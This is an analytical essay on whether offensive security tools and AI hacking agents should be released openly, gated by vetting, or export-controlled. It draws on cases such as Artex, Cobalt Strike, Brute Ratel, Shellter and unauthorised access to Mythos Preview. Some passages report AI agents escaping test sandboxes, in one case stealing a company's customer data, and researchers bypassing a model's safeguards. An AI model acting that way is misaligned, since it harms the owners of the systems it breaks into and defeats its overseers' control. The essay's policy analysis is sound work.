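Security professionals were arguing about publishing offensive tools long before AI agents. In 2019 Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant wrote an essay against releasing such tools without restriction. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a hostile reply, quotes Thompson as finding "no viable justification" for unrestricted release. Thompson objected to putting the tools on the public internet, not to the tools themselves. In a passage quoted in Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, he agrees that they help offensive security serve defence.

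A free tool saves attackers the work of writing their own and helps them hide, because investigators who find a common tool learn little about who used it. Defenders may also lack the staff to respond to every release. The show notes to *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020) quote a defender whose organisation struggled to keep up despite having a dozen full-time detection engineers and analysts and million-dollar budgets. The defender asked how the arms race was supposed to help smaller organisations. Others in the same notes reply that defenders improve by seeing more tools.

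Both camps were mostly arguing from experience. Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to supply data in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) by mapping which open-source tools real attackers had used. He compiled leading projects with many different settings to produce the patterns of machine code that each could leave in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples (Litvak, *The OST map*). The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

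The map included every kind of attacker, from ordinary malware gangs to state-backed groups. They most often reused tools for controlling a machine remotely and code for running a program inside another program's memory. Some copied code they barely understood, while more skilled groups altered it and built it into their own tools. Turla, a state-linked group, had used Metasploit for two years as a first step into victims' networks. If defenders caught that step, they found only a tool that anyone could have used.

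Two of the results support open release. Attackers seldom used open-source tools to steal passwords. According to ZDNet, Litvak's explanation was that better ones were on sale in criminal forums. For that task at least, criminals did have their own supply. Litvak could also write signatures for the open-source code because it was public, and Intezer used the method to find samples from the Lazarus group that almost no security software had detected.

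Litvak's map shows which groups adopted a tool. It doesn't show how many attacks would have failed or never happened without it, since a gang might have bought or written a substitute. Litvak also didn't measure how much the same tools helped defenders. He told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing, though he doubted the value of publishing complete frameworks and remote-control tools, which give an intruder everything needed for the next attack. Recorded Future also found attackers using open-source tools, which made up more than 40% of its detections when it searched for attackers' control servers in 2020.

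Litvak also noticed that attackers rarely used even powerful tools if operating them took deep understanding. He advised authors to make their code harder to use, or at least to include unusual values that defenders could recognise. AI agents weaken the first suggestion because they can work out how to operate the code for the user. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks, makes this argument about published techniques in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Attackers once had to study a technique, set up a lab and fix their mistakes, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell had long thought the benefits of sharing usually outweighed the harm, but he now expects the most advanced work to move into private groups.

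### Artex after publication

Artex is the closest thing to a direct test of open release for AI agents. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) dates the tool's publication to 26 July, while Greig dates it to August. Attackers were using it within weeks. By the time Artex's author withdrew it, other users had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, and translated and renamed versions are still circulating.

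Sliver, which Bishop Fox's *Hacking Tools and Research* describes as an open-source alternative to Cobalt Strike, spread more slowly. It became public in late 2019, and Microsoft (2022) had seen attackers adopting it since December 2020, about a year later. The difference between a year and a few weeks fits Fussell's warning, though investigators may have noticed Artex sooner.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that Artex's open release and the surviving copies "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt it, mainly criminals after money and groups linked to China. One of the China-linked groups used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the agents at important decisions. If Artex had not existed, these groups might have chosen Villager, CyberStrikeAI or another open agent.

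Defenders have also gained something. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws in Artex itself. But Amazon executives told DiMolfetta (2026) that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when such tools leave recognisable traces (*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

The developer platform WorkOS experienced both the harm and the benefit of open release. A researcher was running Artex in a security evaluation when the agent escaped its isolated environment, broke into one of WorkOS's internal sales applications and took customer data. The researcher deleted the data. WorkOS cut its internal tools off from the internet and changed its credentials. Zorz reports that it also began using Artex to test its own systems, which open release allowed it to do without applying for access.

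### What the gates cost defenders

OpenAI's own figures are the clearest evidence that gates block defenders' work. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is an internal test of how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits, getting past a login or gaining an administrator's rights. OpenAI published these results in August:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
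|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Approval for Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed the separate filters but not the refusals trained into Sol. Even Red customers had reason to complain before August, since GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than two in five requests.

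The test measures willingness to help, so a completed answer may still be wrong. OpenAI also chose requests from the most sensitive part of security work, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how often Sol refuses to review code or analyse malware. In a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote reports that were too short. Blue customers therefore seem to lose mainly help with proving that a flaw is exploitable. That help can matter a great deal to a volunteer maintainer such as Daniel Stenberg, who had to work out which of the reports sent to cURL described real vulnerabilities.

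OpenAI does not explain how it decides that a model has completed a request, and automated scoring of this kind can be badly wrong. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an AI judge counted 40% of attempts to trick Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. Errors that large could change the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain the gap between 2.0% and 95.0%.

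Anthropic has reduced its blocking without openly releasing the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary and hindered defenders. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit building, and passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

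Those who need more must apply and wait. Anthropic's two-week target for its Red Team tier has already slipped, and even the two days it aims for at the lowest tier is a long time during an attack. Zorz recounts an Artex case, described by Microsoft, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked passwords and keys to stealing data.

Lone testers cannot submit new applications for Anthropic's upper tiers or OpenAI's Red tier, and they cannot buy Nighthawk. They can download Artex or CAI today, though they may have to pair it with a weaker open-weight model. Nobody knows how many break-ins these restrictions have caused, so there is much stronger evidence that they lead to lost work than that they harm security.

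### The gatekeepers' reply

AI companies acknowledge that their safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, as developers try to avoid giving criminals the same abilities. OpenAI says it vets users because a model with fewer safeguards can do harm through misuse or its own misaligned behaviour. Training a new model for approved users produced the rise from 57.3% to 95.0%, which suggests that developers can fix some of the problem without publishing anything.

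They can also reach small organisations through intermediaries. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval forbids customers from passing the capability on, but Axios reports that the company has allowed partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco to build its models into security products and services. A small firm that can afford a partner's service gets some of the protection without having to apply itself. This arrangement does much less for a lone tester who wants to direct the model.

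Gatekeepers can also reverse a mistake more easily. OpenAI can close an account or tighten a filter, but Artex's author could not recall 12,000 copies. SpecterOps seems to accept this distinction. It still publishes a free edition of BloodHound, but it has joined OpenAI's partner programme for advanced models, and Frank writes that wider access to those models "also requires authorization, safeguards, accountable use".

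## The case for holding the capability back

Closing a user's account blocks further requests but does not remove exploits the user has already saved. Some people therefore want developers or governments to withhold the most capable tools temporarily. A developer can delay a release or limit it to a few dozen organisations, and a government can require a licence to export the tool.

Waiting is attractive while nobody can estimate the harm, because a developer can still release a delayed tool later but may be unable to correct a premature release. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless applies this reasoning to governments, arguing that a fast and sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

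The people harmed also had no say in the decision to sell or publish the tool. A vendor and its customer both gain from a sale, but a hospital patient whose operation is delayed by a ransomware gang never agreed to it. The 67,000 people whose data criminals stole with Artex had no part in its author's decision to publish it. Vendors bear little of this harm, so they have too little reason to be careful, which is an argument for letting a government decide. However, the patient also suffers if the hospital's own testers lacked a tool that would have found the flaw first.

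The value of a delay depends largely on whether defenders use the extra time. Most supporters of delay would still give the tool to a small group so that someone can find the flaws it could reveal. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that defenders need longer, but also that a delay achieves little unless someone pays for the repairs.

### Nighthawk's export licence

Governments have controlled the export of hacking frameworks for years. Britain treats Nighthawk as a dual-use good, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so MDSec needs a licence to export it. Nighthawk falls under category 4D004, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". The control lists define intrusion software, roughly, as a program that is built to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes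 data or makes another program run instructions supplied from outside.

Nighthawk's implant fits that definition. Category 4D004 covers the control server and the software that builds and delivers implants, but not an implant by itself. An analyst who finds a malicious program on a victim's machine can therefore send a sample to a colleague abroad without a 4D004 licence.

Before MDSec began selling Nighthawk, Britain's trade department vetted the company and granted it several open general licences, which let an exporter supply any approved country without applying for each sale. MDSec's licences covered the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the United States. The company chose not to apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere, and rejected every enquiry from outside the list. By its own account, it had turned away many more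 buyers for this reason than it had accepted.

A geographic rule is easy to apply because it requires no judgement about the buyer. It also reduces the number of places from which a copy could leak. But it does not stop a gang from buying through a shell company in an approved country, so MDSec also checks owners and intended use. MDSec does not say how many of the rejected buyers were dishonest, so its refusals show that the control restricted sales, but not that it prevented crimes.

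### The Wassenaar dispute

Category 4D004 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control them under their own laws. In 2013 the group added entries for the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, the technology for making and using those platforms, and the technology for developing intrusion software itself.

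The United States took more than eight years to put its version into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many said the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Many also said the rule would require licences for a large amount of legitimate security work.

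The third main objection was that controlling technology for the "development" of intrusion software could cripple research. Suppose an American finds a flaw in a German company's product. To get it fixed, the American has to explain to the company how an attack works, and that explanation might count as controlled technology. The flaw would then remain unfixed while the American waited for permission to report it.

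The American government dropped the proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the group published three changes. It used the narrower term "command and control" for the hardware and software, so that the entries focused on tools people can use maliciously. It also excluded technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, and products that only provide basic software updates.

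The American rule took effect in March 2022 and includes a licence exception for exports to most destinations. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it restricts sales to many foreign governments and to private buyers in countries that raise security concerns. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The seller must therefore judge before the sale whether users will have permission, which is also what separates a penetration test from a crime.

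Some researchers still objected. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) describes one comment warning that the controls would discourage work across borders, because companies would have to check whether a researcher was acting for a government before talking to that researcher. The bureau agreed that companies would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because hostile governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. Only 12 comments arrived this time. The 2017 changes had probably addressed much of the original complaint, although some critics may have given up.

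American export rules also do not cover published software. An open-source framework such as Sliver normally needs no export licence, because anyone can download it. The rules therefore restrict a vendor that sells to chosen customers more than an author who gives the same capability to everyone.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the wider market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. Its founding declaration sets out four principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Under these, states and vendors should act lawfully, avoid unintended harm, check whom they deal with, and let buyers understand the supply chain. Governments that support the code of practice for states, which followed in April 2025, commit to regulating their own use of these tools, controlling exports, and favouring responsible vendors when they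 buy. MDSec's checks on owners and intended use are the kind of care the declaration calls for from vendors. Neither document is legally binding.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI waited

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the company itself judged the model too dangerous for public release and offered it only to Project Glasswing's partners. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), reports that the company held the model back because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction.

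In June Anthropic said that before releasing a model this capable to everyone, it needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow helpful work. To its knowledge, no AI developer had built them. It also regarded verifying and patching flaws as the bottleneck. A wider release might therefore have produced more reports than anyone could handle.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few Glasswing partners received, but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. The new safeguards were strong but imprecise, which may explain how Anthropic could release the model so soon after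 saying that adequate safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had kept this level of capability from the public for about two months.

OpenAI delayed Astra after running its own tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level on its scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

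Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. The company's statement did not announce a later release date.

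OpenAI had already slowed some training because of the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

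By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but now judged the safeguards sufficient. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and Astra launched later in September.

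OpenAI spent these weeks mainly on its own safeguards, not on repairing other people's software. Defenders did get some help. Axios reported that within days of the August announcement, OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated one level below Critical.

A company that delays a release still runs the model internally, and the Hugging Face break-in involved no outside customer. OpenAI accepts that unauthorised actions by a model are a risk during development as well as after release. A developer that withholds a model therefore still needs to contain it, and it would lose control altogether if the weights were stolen.

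### The American directive of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to end their own delays, but on 12 June 2026 the American government imposed one on Anthropic, three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

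The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. An administration official instead attributed the order to the company's response to the problem, in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

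The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

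Both grounds require an export, and it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as one. A program leaves Britain when MDSec sells Nighthawk abroad, but when a Canadian sends Claude a question, only the answer crosses the border, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

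Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States leave out finished programs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from one. The rule on military intelligence also names specific countries, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

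The order quickly drew objections. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* says the group helped draft an open letter on 14 June asking for a more transparent process. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence supported the order, whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

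On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards.

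Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The suit therefore did not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

The government influenced another release without a formal order. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

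### Law-abiding vendors and divided allies

Export controls on lawful sellers can reduce what criminals are able to steal, even though, as critics often object, such controls bind only people who obey the law. Criminals got Cobalt Strike because a lawful company made and sold it. Controls work best when criminals have no good substitute. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were sound, the directive did not meet that condition, since people abroad could get the same help from other models. A control on abilities that only one or two developers have would be easier to defend, for as long as their lead lasted.

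Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, but argues that no developer could release a new model if one narrow way past its safeguards were enough to force a recall. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects more broadly, warning that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The concern about money is weaker where a delay comes with funding for repairs, but the June directive provided none.

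Controls can also leave allied defenders without tools that their American counterparts have. The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing while the directive was in force, saw it as evidence that one government could abruptly change who has access to such models. They argue that European organisations depend on American models whose terms they do not control, so they need their own safeguards.

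A control can treat many allies alike. Nighthawk's licences covered the whole European Union and several other friendly countries, but they left out others, including South Korea, an American ally and a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A South Korean bank preparing for attacks like those carried out with Artex could not have bought Nighthawk, even if it passed all of MDSec's other checks.

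## Does vetting keep criminals out?

Turning away an honest South Korean bank is easier to justify if the same checks also turn away criminals. The makers of Cobalt Strike, Brute Ratel and Shellter all screened their customers, and criminals obtained all three products anyway. In some of these cases, though, the vendor may well have judged the buyer correctly, and the buyer's copy leaked afterwards.

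### Cobalt Strike

The vendor of Cobalt Strike screens everyone who buys the framework or asks for a trial. *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) says this screening keeps the asking price high on criminal markets, and gives the example of Conti, a ransomware gang that spent $60,000 to acquire a valid copy.

Hu does not say who supplied Conti with the software. The gang may have used a front company, or a real customer may have sold its licence, so it is unclear which check failed. The $60,000 price is some evidence that screening worked, because the gang probably wouldn't have paid so much if it could have ordered the software under its own name. But a ransomware gang can earn that back from one victim, so such a price mainly deters smaller criminals.

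A cracked copy costs much less than a valid one. Hu found that most cracked copies carry a known identifier that helps defenders recognise them, which may be why Conti wanted a valid copy. The attackers' Beacons carried such identifiers in the break-ins that Hu's team had investigated. Screening had therefore made valid copies scarce, but criminals still used the tool.

In the best-known leak, someone shared the source code of Cobalt Strike 4.0 on GitHub in November 2020, about 11 months after the vendor released that version. A seller also offered the code on the criminal forum Exploit. Thomas writes in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* that the leak gave criminals freer access, and that ransomware crews and state-backed groups then adopted the framework widely.

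Hu's measurements only weakly support this account. Hu's team collected about 128,000 Beacons from more than 24,000 control servers between 2018 and 2022. The number of servers online peaked in April 2021, five months after the leak. Hu could not explain the peak, but did note a 3% rise in modified and probably malicious Beacons that month. The server count also includes servers run by honest red teams.

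The vendor could refuse updates to a customer it caught, but revoking a licence had no effect on a cracked copy, which ran without one. MDSec blames self-hosted trials for leaks of Cobalt Strike, but the clearest account of a cracked trial concerns the Acunetix scanner.

### The Acunetix trial

Invicti Security, a Texas company, sells Acunetix, a tool that website operators use to find weaknesses in their sites. Invicti confirmed to KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that somebody had altered the free trial version so that it ran without a valid licence key. Users get a free trial before they pay, so the vendor has to rely mainly on the licence check to prevent unauthorised use.

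A criminal service called Araneida ran the cracked Acunetix scanner on its own servers and rented out access, so customers did not have to find, crack or install a copy. It also disguised the source of their scans. Its channel on the messaging app Telegram had nearly 500 subscribers. In September 2024 the seller boasted there that customers had taken over more than 30,000 websites in six months, though that figure is advertising and may be exaggerated. At least 20 installations of a similar service, also built on cracked Acunetix, catered to Mandarin speakers.

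The seller had advertised Araneida on crime forums since 2022. Researchers said publicly in June 2023 that they suspected a cracked copy of Acunetix was in use, but this was not confirmed until December 2024, after the business had run more or less openly for about two years. Invicti's security chief said the company had been playing "cat and mouse" with the sellers for a while. Invicti can strengthen the licence check in later versions, but that won't affect the copies criminals are already running on their servers.

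### Brute Ratel

Criminals became interested in Brute Ratel partly because security products had become good at detecting Cobalt Strike. Some reportedly set up sham companies in the United States to pass the licence verification required by Brute Ratel's developer, Chetan Nayak. Nayak could still revoke a licence if he discovered what such a company was doing.

In July 2022 the security company Sophos confirmed finding Brute Ratel alongside Cobalt Strike in an attack by the ransomware gang ALPHV. That was 19 months after Brute Ratel's launch and two months before its best-known leak. So at least one gang had the framework before the cracked copy appeared, although Thomas does not say whether ALPHV used a sham company to get it.

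On 13 September 2022, somebody uploaded a valid copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products and lets security companies download them. According to Nayak, a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the licence check. The cracked version passed through private Telegram groups and reached at least five major crime forums. By 28 September, Nayak was publicly blaming a competitor.

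The competitor was MDSec, the maker of Nighthawk. BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who uploaded the file. Knowing who did would show which check failed. The uploader could have been a careless tester seeing whether antivirus products recognised the file, a disloyal employee, a thief or one of the sham companies. Better checks on buyers would have helped only against a sham company.

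Nayak could still refuse to supply new versions, but revoking a licence did not disable cracked copies, which did not check for one. Before the crack, each gang had to deceive Nayak or find somebody who had done so. Afterwards, any member of the forums could get the tool, so one failure made the screening of every other buyer ineffective, at least for that version.

### Shellter Elite 11.0

The Shellter Project released Shellter Elite 11.0 on 16 April 2025. The earliest criminal sample listed in Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* dates from 27 April, 11 days later. Criminals used the product to hide infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other private data from a victim's computer.

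The vendor limited the countries it sold to, checked the organisations that applied and bound them with a licence agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* quotes the vendor as saying that vetting had prevented any such incident since it launched Shellter Pro Plus in February 2023, a period of 26 months.

The leaked copy then spread quickly, and by 16 May a seller was offering it on a popular crime forum. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025) reports that some gangs probably adopted the product after it went on sale there. These gangs sent fake sponsorship offers to YouTube creators and posted links to supposed game modifications under videos about game cheats. The April attacks came before the forum offer, so at least one group had an earlier source.

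The Shellter Project concluded that a company that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy. It did not say publicly how, and journalists' accounts differ. SecurityWeek writes that somebody stole the copy from the customer, whereas Infosecurity Magazine calls the customer malicious. The 11-day interval would fit a criminal who bought the product to misuse it. It would also fit a real firm with a dishonest employee or poor security, and more thorough vetting might not have stopped either problem.

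The vendor, the Shellter Project, then accused Elastic, the security company that exposed the abuse, of keeping quiet about it for several months in order to publish a surprise report. The vendor said it would have sent the same customer a new version with better evasion if unrelated personal reasons had not delayed it. Elastic replied that it first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published within two weeks of identifying the tool. The attacks had begun in April, which may explain the vendor's "several months", but by Elastic's dates it was silent for a few weeks at most.

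Elastic and the Shellter Project both had a reasonable case. Elastic's customers needed to know how to detect the attacks, and warning a vendor first can delay publication. But Elastic had samples that allowed Shellter to identify the customer, and until Shellter received them, it might have supplied that customer again. Shellter later said it did not object to publication and only wished it had heard earlier.

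Once the vendor knew about the leak, it could cut off the customer and change the next version. The leaked copy's licence also expired on 17 April 2026, after which files made with it would lose their licensed features unless somebody removed the licence check. In July 2025 the vendor promised stronger licence controls, but acknowledged that nobody had broken the existing ones in this case. Tying each copy to the buyer's computers might have helped, at least until someone cracked that control.

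### Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The article, published two weeks later, relied on an unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

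One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that member's login and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where Anthropic kept the model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the group entered through a system reserved for outside vendors. None of Project Glasswing's partners seems to have been at fault, and vetting them more thoroughly would not have fixed the weakness that the group used.

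The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks, reportedly for harmless tasks. *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, from The Decoder, says the group did not carry out cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE reports that the users avoided hacking tasks because they did not want to be caught. This suggests they expected Anthropic to notice such requests, which may have limited what they did. Anthropic's checks had already failed to keep them out, so the good outcome depended partly on the users' choice.

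Anthropic said in April that it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's use of Mythos by closing its access route. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings, so it is unclear whether the group also reached other unreleased models, as Bloomberg's source claimed.

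Anthropic's later statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers incidents in which the models themselves gained unauthorised access to real computers during safety tests. Three involved an error in an outside evaluator's set-up. These are separate from the April case, but they give developers another reason to examine their suppliers as closely as their customers.

Some also claim that a group linked to China gained access to Mythos, but there is too little public evidence to count this as a leak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said this suspicion was part of the reason for the June export order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Fortune, 2026) adds that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White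 House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The dispute over SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, is about whom to approve. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reports that it was one of roughly 150 organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom denies the ties. The wider SK Group has large business interests in China and held a stake in a Chinese state-owned phone company until 2009. Nobody doubts that SK Telecom is a real company with networks to defend, but identity checks cannot settle how much foreign business should disqualify a customer, and Anthropic and the White House evidently disagreed about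 that.

### Which checks failed

The cases fall into four main routes, with some overlap where nobody has established the facts.

| Route | Case | How quickly | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False buyer | Sham companies buying Brute Ratel | First attack mentioned by Thomas came 19 months after launch, route unconfirmed | Revoke the licence |
| Careless or disloyal customer | Shellter Elite 11.0; possibly the Brute Ratel upload | Shellter: 11 days after release. Brute Ratel: on crime forums about two weeks after the upload | Stop supplying the customer; change later versions |
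| Trial copy | Acunetix | On sale as a service from 2022, confirmed in December 2024 | Strengthen later trials |
| Contractor | Mythos Preview | Same day | Close the login and the route |
| Unknown | Conti's copy of Cobalt Strike; the 4.0 source code | Source code public after about 11 months | Withhold updates |

The times can't be used to rank the vendors' checks because they start from different events. Brute Ratel's 19 months run from the launch of a new product, while Shellter's 11 days run from the release of one version of an established product whose vetting had held for two years. Criminals may also have used any of these tools before anyone noticed.

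Stricter vetting would mainly have helped against buyers posing as legitimate customers. MDSec's ownership check is meant to catch sham firms like those that reportedly bought Brute Ratel, and its ban on self-hosted trials would have prevented a leak like the one at Acunetix. Neither rule prevents a legitimate customer from losing control of its copy.

The AI developers' login rules and caps on users address that problem more directly, but a disloyal employee with a valid key can still misuse the model. Rules for customers also do little about contractors, who may need to test the model before any customer gets access.

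### The arithmetic of many customers

Even a very reliable set of customers becomes likely to produce a leak as the set grows. Suppose that each customer has the same chance *p* of leaking in a year, and that one customer's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that a particular customer does not leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* customers leaks is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

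1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, each customer has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a leak. For 50 customers, the size of Project Glasswing at its start, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one leak. For 200 customers, roughly the number Anthropic planned in June, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. The 1% is only an illustration, so the table also shows the result for customers who are a tenth as likely to leak.

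| Customers | Chance of a leak within a year if *p* = 1% | If *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

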